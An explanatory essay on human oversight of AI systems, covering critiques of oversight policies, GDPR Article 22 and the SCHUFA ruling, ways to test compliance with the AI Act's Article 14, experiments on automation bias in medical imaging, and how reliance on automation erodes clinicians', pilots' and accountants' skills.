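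The second overseer sees the error but can do nothing about it. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, mentions a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that required written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Its staff had causal power, but using it took extra effort. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who expect to have to report an override may let a bad output stand if they doubt that they could explain themselves well. These people still have the power to override the output but no longer intend to use it.

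The third overseer has the authority and the time but cannot judge the outputs. The overseer may have lost the skill, which practice might restore. Or the system may rely on patterns that people cannot see, so that no human could judge its outputs and practice will not help. Either way, the overseer's interventions are guesses. If the system is right 95% of the time, an override made at random will replace a right output far more often than a wrong one. The oversight is therefore nominal, because this overseer does least harm by never intervening.

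The fourth case is the most difficult, because perfect agreement could come from an attentive reviewer or from one who has stopped looking. The difference is whether the reviewer would have disagreed if the output had been wrong, which is the same kind of "what if" that tracking relies on. An attentive reviewer meets all four conditions even without ever having prevented any harm, but may not stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and that a long period without bad consequences can produce "learned carelessness". An infallible system would have no errors to oversee, but in practice an overseer knows only that the system has been right so far.

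Deskilling mainly weakens epistemic access. It can also reduce causal power when intervening takes skill, as manual control did for Bainbridge's plant operators. It largely leaves self-control and intentions intact. A deskilled doctor can be alert, conscientious and fully authorised and still not know that their skills have declined, so supervisors who look for carelessness or bad faith will not find the problem.

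### Green's case against oversight policies

Green, then at the University of Michigan, doubts that laws should rely on overseers at all. Green's article surveys 41 policy documents from around the world on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds two flaws in these policies.

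One reason oversight can be nominal is that people cannot reliably do what policies require. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges err in the other direction by often overriding algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Showing people how an algorithm works doesn't reliably help. Some studies found that explanations made people trust the algorithm's recommendations more even when these were wrong.

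The other flaw is that requiring oversight that does not work makes a bad system look safe and gives institutions permission to use it. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score but relied on judges' discretion to address them. It upheld the sentence on the ground that it would have been the same without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and in that case it has to be good enough to do so.

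Oversight also shifts blame onto the people who operate the system. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the department disciplined the officers involved. The chief had separately admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use such a system were more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

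Sterz and colleagues reply that oversight should not be dismissed before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective. They cite studies in which people caught a system's errors, and Green accepts that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also point to designs that use human judgement more selectively. In one, the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

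Another reply is that much of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. An endoscopist can look at the tissue the software has marked, and a laboratory can examine the polyp afterwards. This makes false alarms much easier to oversee than risk scores. These checks do not help with missed adenomas, because a doctor who misses one usually gets no feedback.

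The AI Act is also less exposed to the second flaw Green identifies than the policies in the survey, because it leaves the overseer only the risks that remain after good design. A manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a poor detector by relying on a doctor to catch its errors. But a regulator could still accept too much remaining risk if it overestimates what the doctor will catch.

Green's proposal would still allow human oversight, but before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. Green and defenders of oversight therefore disagree about the burden of proof. Defenders tend to presume that oversight helps until someone shows that it fails, while Green wants evidence that it works before an agency relies on it. Green's position is stronger, because an institution that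 relies on a safeguard should be able to show that it works. But deskilling is a problem for Green's proposal too, because evidence gathered before adoption describes overseers who have not yet used the system, and it may no longer be true of them three years later.

### The token human in data protection law

EU data protection law addressed nominal human oversight before the AI Act existed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the wording that applied in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express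 their point of view and contest the decision.

Read literally, the word "solely" would let a company claim that its decisions were no longer fully automated by paying someone to click "approve" on every output. Regulators have rejected this reading. Green quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and a similar statement from the UK regulator about rubber-stamped decisions. Under this guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. The regulators also warn that a reviewer who agrees with the system too often may not count as human involvement. This test is risky because an attentive reviewer of a very accurate system will also agree nearly every time, as the fourth hard case shows.

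The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her credit score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

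The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid the rules by splitting the process in two. The agency would say it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. A score that plays a determining role therefore falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee is involved at the end of the process. The Court did not say how much a person must contribute for a decision to stop being automated, or what that person must know.

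Article 22 of the GDPR would rarely apply to CADe, since the doctor searches the bowel and decides what to remove. Software that sorted scans so that low-scoring ones never reached a radiologist would be closer to the SCHUFA case. The GDPR test is whether someone genuinely took part in the decision, while the AI Act test is whether that person can reduce the risk. A doctor who considers every case carefully but no longer recognises flat adenomas would meet the GDPR test but not the AI Act's.

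### Checklists and planted errors

To enforce Article 14, an authority would need a way to tell effective oversight from nominal oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two approaches, with many possible mixtures.

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been told about over-reliance on AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. These checks are cheap and much the same for every product. However, they show only that something exists or has happened, not that the overseer catches errors. The list also has no natural end, since it could go on to specify particular skills or the longest permitted shift. Without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

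Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period, and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The researchers can plant the errors, as in AESIA's "forced error" mode. They must also include plenty of correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

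Experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they are expensive and need specialists to design and interpret them. Results from one hospital or product may not carry over to another. For some harms, such as unfairness, experts disagree about what counts as an error. Errors are easier to define in colonoscopy, because researchers can use recorded procedures in which they know where the polyps are. But researchers cannot use a recording to test how well the doctor steers the endoscope to bring hidden parts of the bowel into view, and withholding the AI's marks during a real procedure could harm the patient.

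Small samples also make test results imprecise. Suppose a doctor watches 20 clips in which the software has missed a polyp, and finds 15 of the polyps. The doctor's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. To detect a fall from 75% to 65% with reasonable confidence, a hospital would need more than 300 new clips in each round of testing. It could reach that number by pooling the results of its eight endoscopists, but the pooled figure might hide a large decline in one doctor's performance.

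The paper suggests combining the methods by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money but probably miss deskilling, because a checklist that confirms the training took place and the stop button works would give a clear answer even for a deskilled doctor. The paper leaves open how often to repeat an experiment, though it mentions system updates and staff changes as possible triggers. Deskilling can happen without either, so a hospital would also have to retest its doctors at regular intervals.

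## Automation bias: why overseers accept wrong outputs

Suppose a doctor takes a test with planted errors and misses half of the polyps that the software left unmarked. The doctor may have lost the ability to find such polyps (deskilling), or may still have it but have searched less carefully because the software was running (automation bias). Repeating the test on similar clips with the software off would help to tell the two apart. The doctor should then find more of the polyps if the cause was automation bias, but not if it was deskilling.

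Automation bias can affect someone who has lost no skill. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiology residents assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. When the residents put an image in the correct category of suspicion despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the wrong next step for the patient, in line with the AI, 19.4% of the time. A test of their ability to read those images would not have detected these errors.

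### Wrong marks and missing marks

Overseers make an error of commission when they follow a wrong output, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study that illustrates errors of commission, in which clinicians using software that reads electrocardiograms accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

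A doctor using computer-aided detection (CADe) during a colonoscopy makes an error of commission by removing harmless tissue because the system drew a green square around it, and an error of omission by missing an adenoma because no square appeared. Errors of omission should be the bigger problem for CADe, since checking an unmarked screen takes much more work than checking a marked spot.

*MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. Clinicians find that absence more reassuring the more they trust the system to detect problems.

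Some of that reassurance is justified. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a one in five chance that a doubtful fold hides an adenoma. If the software marks 88% of adenomas and leaves 95% of harmless folds unmarked, the lack of a mark lowers the chance to about 3%. But if the doctor suspects a flat adenoma, and the software marks only half of those, the chance is still about 12%. (The 88% is the FDA's figure for GI Genius, and the other numbers are illustrative.) A doctor who knows the software's average sensitivity but not its weak spots will trust the lack of a mark too much in the cases where the software needs a human check.

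### Effort, trust and rare errors

People accept wrong outputs partly because checking takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews medical research and finds that clinicians defer more to an AI output the harder it is to verify.

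Overseers also trust a system more after a run of correct outputs, even though they may have seen few or no examples of the errors that matter.

Breast screening shows how rare those errors can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about eight in every 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer that was found at screening or before the next round. If software missed one in ten such cancers, a reader would encounter a cancer it had missed about once in 1,250 examinations. A reader who trusted the software whenever it found no cancer would save a lot of time and nearly always be right, but might not hear about the exceptions until years later.

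The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited suggest that people also struggle to stay alert for rare errors. Even a busy endoscopist can stop looking for unmarked polyps when the software seems to mark every polyp.

### Experiments in medical imaging

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament on 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan once with AI and once without, in randomised order, with 14 days between the rounds. The AI gave a diagnosis and a level of confidence.

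The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 assisted readings. In 132 of these mistakes (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer without it, which Wang and colleagues count as automation bias. In another 833 readings, clinicians corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's correct diagnosis.

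The 45.5% figure is high partly because the AI had prevented most of the other mistakes, and the same 132 cases make up only 1.7% of all readings. For oversight, the most useful measure is how often clinicians accepted the AI's error after reading the scan correctly alone, because they had shown they could catch those errors. Wang and colleagues' data imply that this happened in about 24% of such readings. This may still overstate the bias, since people sometimes change their minds when they read a difficult scan a second time, and no group read the scans twice without AI.

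The results are also fairly encouraging for human oversight. The AI alone was right in about 91% of readings, so clinicians and AI together did better than either did separately. Gaube and colleagues describe this synergy as the most demanding form of oversight.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. They abandoned correct estimates after seeing wrong AI ones at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

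A 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust in the system, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

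That gap compares mammograms with wrong suggestions to mammograms with correct ones, so it does not measure how much worse the readers did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, a far higher error rate than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but a poor guide to how often it misleads them at work.

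#### Cancers that the AI missed

Dratsch and colleagues tested wrong suggestions, but the greater concern with CADe is missing suggestions. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied these in *Automation bias in action* (2026) with ten readers from the UK's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed.

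On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (about ten cancers) without the AI and 39% (five or six) with it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier finding that wrong prompts from older computer-aided detection software also made readers miss cancers they had identified unaided.

The readers handled false marks much better. On the 14 cases without cancer that the AI wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, on which six of the ten readers marked a false positive without the AI and two did with it. The AI had also marked this mammogram, but its low suspicion scores may have reassured the readers.

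The order of the rounds could also explain this pattern. All the readers did the unaided round first, and if they had become less willing to recall patients by the second, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did. The eye-tracking data support automation bias only weakly. On the missed cancers, the readers fixated 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, a small change compared with the fall in sensitivity. Perhaps they saw many of the cancers and decided that a patch the AI hadn't marked was probably harmless.

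The research team suggested that manufacturers should prioritize reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false marks. But manufacturers usually reduce misses by lowering the threshold for a mark, which adds marks, and reading times rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

#### Wrong advice from people

Automation bias may have little to do with whether advice comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

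People can even be more sceptical of AI than of other people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which a second reader reviews the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. Overseers who are good at rejecting wrong outputs may not make up for a system that produces more of them.

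### Experience as partial protection

Experience protected the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment to some extent, as Sánchez's account of their results shows.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

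The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked results only while the system was working could not have told which readers would cope when it failed.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gradient. Over 200 scans, wrong AI diagnoses misled each sports medicine expert 1.6 times on average, each trainee 3.1 times and each clinician from outside the specialty 4.5 times. The experts were misled least even though they had the most correct answers that the AI could have changed. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment. But experience is not enough to prevent automation bias. Taib and colleagues' readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the missed cancers when the AI was on.

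An overseer who feels confident after seeing an AI's output may not have checked it. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while greater confidence during the assisted round was associated with more reliance. Confidence in the assisted round may come partly from the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when radiology residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

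These results support the premise that overseers need skill independent of a system to detect its errors. They also show that this skill is not enough, so a hospital could prevent deskilling completely and still have overseers who accept wrong outputs.

### Does awareness reduce the bias?

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act relies on overseers staying aware of automation bias, which assumes that people who know about the bias can counteract it.

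Before the test, Wang and colleagues showed clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system completely, especially when its stated confidence was low. Yet the AI misled them more often when its stated confidence was only 25%. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. They apparently believed that they had spotted its mistakes.

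*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a comparable result from chest X-rays, where clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, takes the 45.5% figure as proof that Article 14(4)(b) anticipates automation bias but cannot prevent it. That goes too far. The warning in the study by Wang and colleagues did not eliminate the bias, but it may have reduced it, which they could not test because they warned every participant.

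Evidence on training has the same gap. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% did. One group's suggestions were sound, while the other's contained serious planted errors in three of the six cases. The second group reasoned significantly less accurately. The course therefore did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

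*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial by the same researchers, in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, three of them with wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. The group that saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

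The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have worked, because an overall accuracy figure does not help a doctor tell a good recommendation from a bad one. But the traffic light is also an automated output, and if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make the doctor even less likely to notice it.

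#### Explanations

Another common proposal is for the AI to show the reasons for its output, so that overseers can judge whether they make sense. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes a randomised study in which hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states used AI models with a deliberate systematic bias. It found that the biased models reduced diagnostic accuracy and that commonly used image-based explanations did not mitigate the harm. Accuracy was 61.7% with the biased model alone and 63.9% with explanations added, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and the difference was not statistically significant.

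Explanations may work better when they make checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone, and other research in which explanations increased over-reliance. It also cites evidence for a procedural change, making people decide before they see the output. A mark on a polyp is already easy to check because it shows the doctor where to look. An unmarked adenoma comes with no explanation, so better explanations of CADe's marks would do little to reduce errors of omission.

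On this evidence, a warning about over-reliance is a weak safeguard. It could probably satisfy Article 14(4)(b), but a provider that relied only on a warning would have trouble showing that it met the general duty of effective oversight in Article 14(1).

### How bias and skill loss could feed each other

Automation bias and deskilling could each make the other worse. A doctor who trusts the software when it flags nothing searches less and gets less practice at finding polyps unaided. As that skill declines, the doctor has less reason to trust their own eye over the software. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes this process in pathologists who examine bone marrow. As AI takes over routine cells, they may lose the "perceptual fluency" they need to recognise its mistakes. Gitau argues for this effect but does not measure it.

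Researchers have measured some steps of this loop much better than others.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong outputs that they could have corrected | Measured repeatedly, mostly in simulations with many more errors than in practice |
| Relying on outputs reduces practice | Measured only indirectly; Taib and colleagues' readers looked slightly less often, but over 60 cases rather than months of work |
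| Less practice lowers unassisted performance | Some observational evidence from colonoscopies with the AI switched off |
| Lower skill makes people accept more wrong outputs | Inferred from comparisons between junior and senior clinicians |

The last step is the least certain. A junior radiologist and a senior one whose skill has faded may perform equally badly without AI, but the senior one may remain confident after years of being right. If confidence in one's own judgement reduces reliance on AI, as Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest, a deskilled expert might accept fewer wrong outputs than a novice would, but might also overrule more correct ones, which would be a different failure of oversight.

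It is also debatable whether a deskilled doctor's greater deference to the software would count as bias. As the doctor's judgement gets worse, following the software becomes the better choice in more cases. The doctor would be acting sensibly, but patients would still lose their protection against the software's errors. Training such a doctor to be more sceptical could lead them to override correct outputs more often.

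To test whether the loop exists, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians for several years and regularly measure both their unassisted performance and their response to planted errors. If the loop is real, the clinicians whose unassisted performance falls most should later accept more wrong outputs, and those who accept the most wrong outputs at the start should later lose the most skill. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough to test either prediction.

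## What deskilling is and how automation causes it

Doctors may find fewer polyps without computer-aided detection (CADe) software than they did before it was introduced, and a loss of skill is only one possible reason. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists deskilling (losing a skill), never-skilling (failing to develop one) and mis-skilling, in which an AI system's errors or biases reinforce wrong behaviour. For example, a doctor who has seen CADe software fail to flag a certain kind of flat lesion hundreds of times might come to regard such lesions as normal tissue.

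These problems do not correspond exactly to career stages. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that mis-skilling can happen at any stage, and that a clinician with long general experience may still understand little about a particular condition. Such a clinician could fail to develop one skill while remaining expert in others.

"Deskilling" also has an older meaning. In the 1970s, Harry Braverman used it to mean splitting work into standard tasks that require less expertise. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues prefer "skill erosion" because "deskilling" can also mean a deliberate strategy of moving work to less skilled staff. A hospital could do this by assigning colonoscopies to less experienced doctors because the software helps them. The job would then require less skill, although no individual doctor would have lost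 any.

### Telling lost skill from other changes

Habit, effort and changes of role can all look like deskilling when someone switches the system off.

| What has changed | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Deskilling | Unassisted performance is below the same person's earlier level, even when the person tries hard, and recovers only with practice |
| Never-skilling | Unassisted performance has never reached the level of colleagues who trained without the system |
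| Mis-skilling | With the system off, the person makes the same kinds of error as the system |
| A temporary habit | Performance drops when the system goes off but returns within a few sessions, without retraining |
| Lower effort | Performance returns as soon as the person has a reason to try, such as a test |
| A deliberate change of role | The employer has reassigned the task, and the person's new job does not depend on the skill |

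To identify deskilling, a hospital needs a record of how well the doctor performed before it introduced the AI system. It also needs repeated measurements, because a single poor result soon after the system is switched off could reflect deskilling, habit or low effort. For example, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, treat a fall in unassisted detection among Polish endoscopists as possible skill decay, but the fall alone does not rule out habit or low effort.

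Habit and effort still matter for oversight, because a doctor who needs ten procedures to readjust to working without the software may also miss an adenoma that the software misses today. But the remedies differ, since a few sessions without the software would fix a habit but might do little for a skill that has faded over years.

A change of role is harder to classify. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses the term "restructuring" for a shift in doctors' core competence from memorising facts to validating and overseeing an AI's output. But the new role may still depend on the old skill. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, review an interview study on the diagnosis of rare diseases in which people feared that AI tools would undermine the expertise clinicians need to validate the tools' results.

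### Which clinical skills might be lost

Natali and colleagues describe five types of deskilling in medicine:

- Technical deskilling is a reduction in the skills that a task requires, because a tool now does part of it.
- Decision-making deskilling is a decline in critical thinking and diagnostic skill through reliance on algorithms.
- Social deskilling is the erosion of interpersonal skills as AI takes over parts of patient care.
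- Moral deskilling is a reduced ability to make appropriate moral judgements.
- Semiotic deskilling is a weaker ability to interpret situations, for example when a doctor attends to the electronic record and overlooks signs from the patient.

CADe mainly threatens the ability to recognise a lesion, which is partly technical and partly diagnostic. The definition of technical deskilling also describes what the task requires rather than what the doctor can do, so it is closer to Braverman's meaning than to the loss of a personal skill.

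The taxonomy is more useful as a list of what to measure than as evidence that doctors are losing skills. In the systematic part of their review, Natali and colleagues found 22 articles. Six were interview studies, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The researchers drew 17 concerns from these articles. Twelve fitted the clinical skills tested in a British examination for physicians, and the other five were about organisations or the use of AI itself. Some articles treated over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, while others treated it as a result.

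### How reliance could weaken a skill

The basic mechanism is loss of practice. People acquire skills by practising them, and Cash and colleagues explain that continued practice protects against forgetting. They distinguish skills from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which seem to resist change. Even training these abilities mostly improves performance on the trained task. A doctor who stops searching for polyps should therefore get worse at finding them, but probably not at concentrating in general.

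How much practice a person loses depends on how they use the system. Someone who asks an AI for a complete answer does less of the work than someone who asks for comments on their own. With CADe, the doctor still watches the whole video and so loses only some of the practice. Software that handled all the simple cases would remove more. One article in Natali and colleagues' review warns that pathologists could then lose familiarity with the most common lesions, and future pathologists might never become fluent with them.

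Practice works less well without feedback. If a green square marks a polyp before the doctor has noticed it, the doctor doesn't learn whether they would have found it. According to *Ontological deskilling*, clinicians who delegate a task lose correction and consolidation as well as repetition. Cash and colleagues cite a school experiment that fits this explanation. Students whose AI tool would solve practice problems for them later did worse on an unaided test than students who had no AI. Students whose AI tutor asked them questions without giving answers did not do worse.

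Reliance could also change how a doctor searches the bowel. A doctor who expects the software to mark polyps might inspect less of the bowel wall, or wait for a mark before looking closely at a doubtful fold. If this became a habit, it could continue when the software is off. There is little direct evidence for this. Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study found only a small change while the AI was on, and because the unaided readings came first, it could not show whether the change lasts after the AI is turned off.

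Loss of confidence may add to the problem. Some of the articles that Natali and colleagues reviewed suggest that clinicians who rely on AI become reluctant to commit to a diagnosis without it. Because the AI is accurate on average, they may assume that it is also more reliable on complex cases, and so hand over the cases that would maintain their judgement. Confidence can fall before skill does, so a doctor who has lost confidence may still perform well in a test.

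Finally, people may not notice the loss, because their assisted results stay good and they rarely see their unassisted ones. Cottingham (2026) reports a proposal that learners who rely on AI may also get worse at monitoring their own reasoning and recognising uncertainty. Poor awareness and low confidence can occur at different times. For example, a doctor could feel competent for years while using the software and become uncertain only on the first day without it.

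### Which skills fade fastest

Research on skill decay began long before medical AI. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of this research, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Similarly, aviation researchers had to decide how long a pilot could safely go without flying.

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) summarise the results in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, lasted well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly. Cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, deteriorated significantly.

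Airline pilots still fly, but automation does much of the work. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator. The researchers varied the amount of automation and recorded the pilots' errors.

The pilots' manual skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the relevant automation off. During arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed assignments with the autopilot on and 7 of 48 when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. They missed 1 of 48 altitude assignments with the autopilot on and 5 of 48 by hand. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with so few pilots the experiment could have missed a modest decline.

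The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. All 16 pilots said something was wrong when the altimeter began to lag, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better. Perhaps their training covered only a few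 familiar failures.

These results qualify Bainbridge's claim that physical skills deteriorate without use. They may also explain part of the decline in cognitive skills. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped routinely following the flight, and that their skills faded as a result. But the same pattern would appear if some pilots were less attentive than others, both in the simulator and at work.

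A larger limitation is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, and there was no comparison group of pilots who flew without it. The experiment therefore identifies which skills were weak without establishing how much of the weakness automation caused.

It is also unclear where finding polyps belongs in this division. Steering an endoscope is a hand-eye skill, and CADe leaves it to the doctor. Recognising a flat adenoma takes both visual search and judgement. The pilots' instrument scanning held up well, which is mildly reassuring, but they knew where each instrument was, and a doctor can't know in advance where an adenoma will be or exactly what it will look like. Cash and colleagues list differences in decay between perceptual, motor and cognitive skills as an open question.

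### Seven years of automated bookkeeping

The accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied shows more clearly how people can lose a skill without noticing. From 2008, its accountants used software to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. These assets lose value each year, and the accounting and tax rules for recording this depreciation differ in complicated ways. The software calculated the depreciation and produced finished tax reports. In 2015, the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked these functions.

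Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatched balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures. The old software had done this automatically, and some of the accountants had not known it was necessary. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to trace the error.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, to reconstruct how this had happened. The software was so reliable that the accountants no longer followed its calculations, kept up with tax rules or checked its reports. One accountant recalled pasting the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax agency. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that feature.

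The firm's managers became complacent too. Work was faster and the reports were correct, so they saw no need to enforce training. They relied on one employee to keep up with the rules and teach the others, and that employee left soon after the firm decided to drop the software. A manager who looked only at the finished reports would have found nothing wrong during those seven years.

The accountants had unhappy clients and possible penalties to worry about, yet they still had to relearn the work through mandatory courses, workshops and attempts to reconstruct the old software's logic. Low effort or habit cannot easily explain that. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change. At least two of them had joined around when the software arrived and had never learned the subject as deeply as their senior colleague, so the firm probably experienced never-skilling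 as well as deskilling.

The evidence comes from people's memories, and nobody tested their skills before or after. The researchers chose to study the firm in depth because they had already found the loss of skill there, so the case cannot show how often such loss happens. But the accountants' situation resembles the legal position of a doctor using CADe, because the accountants remained responsible for reports they could no longer check.

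### When a lost skill matters

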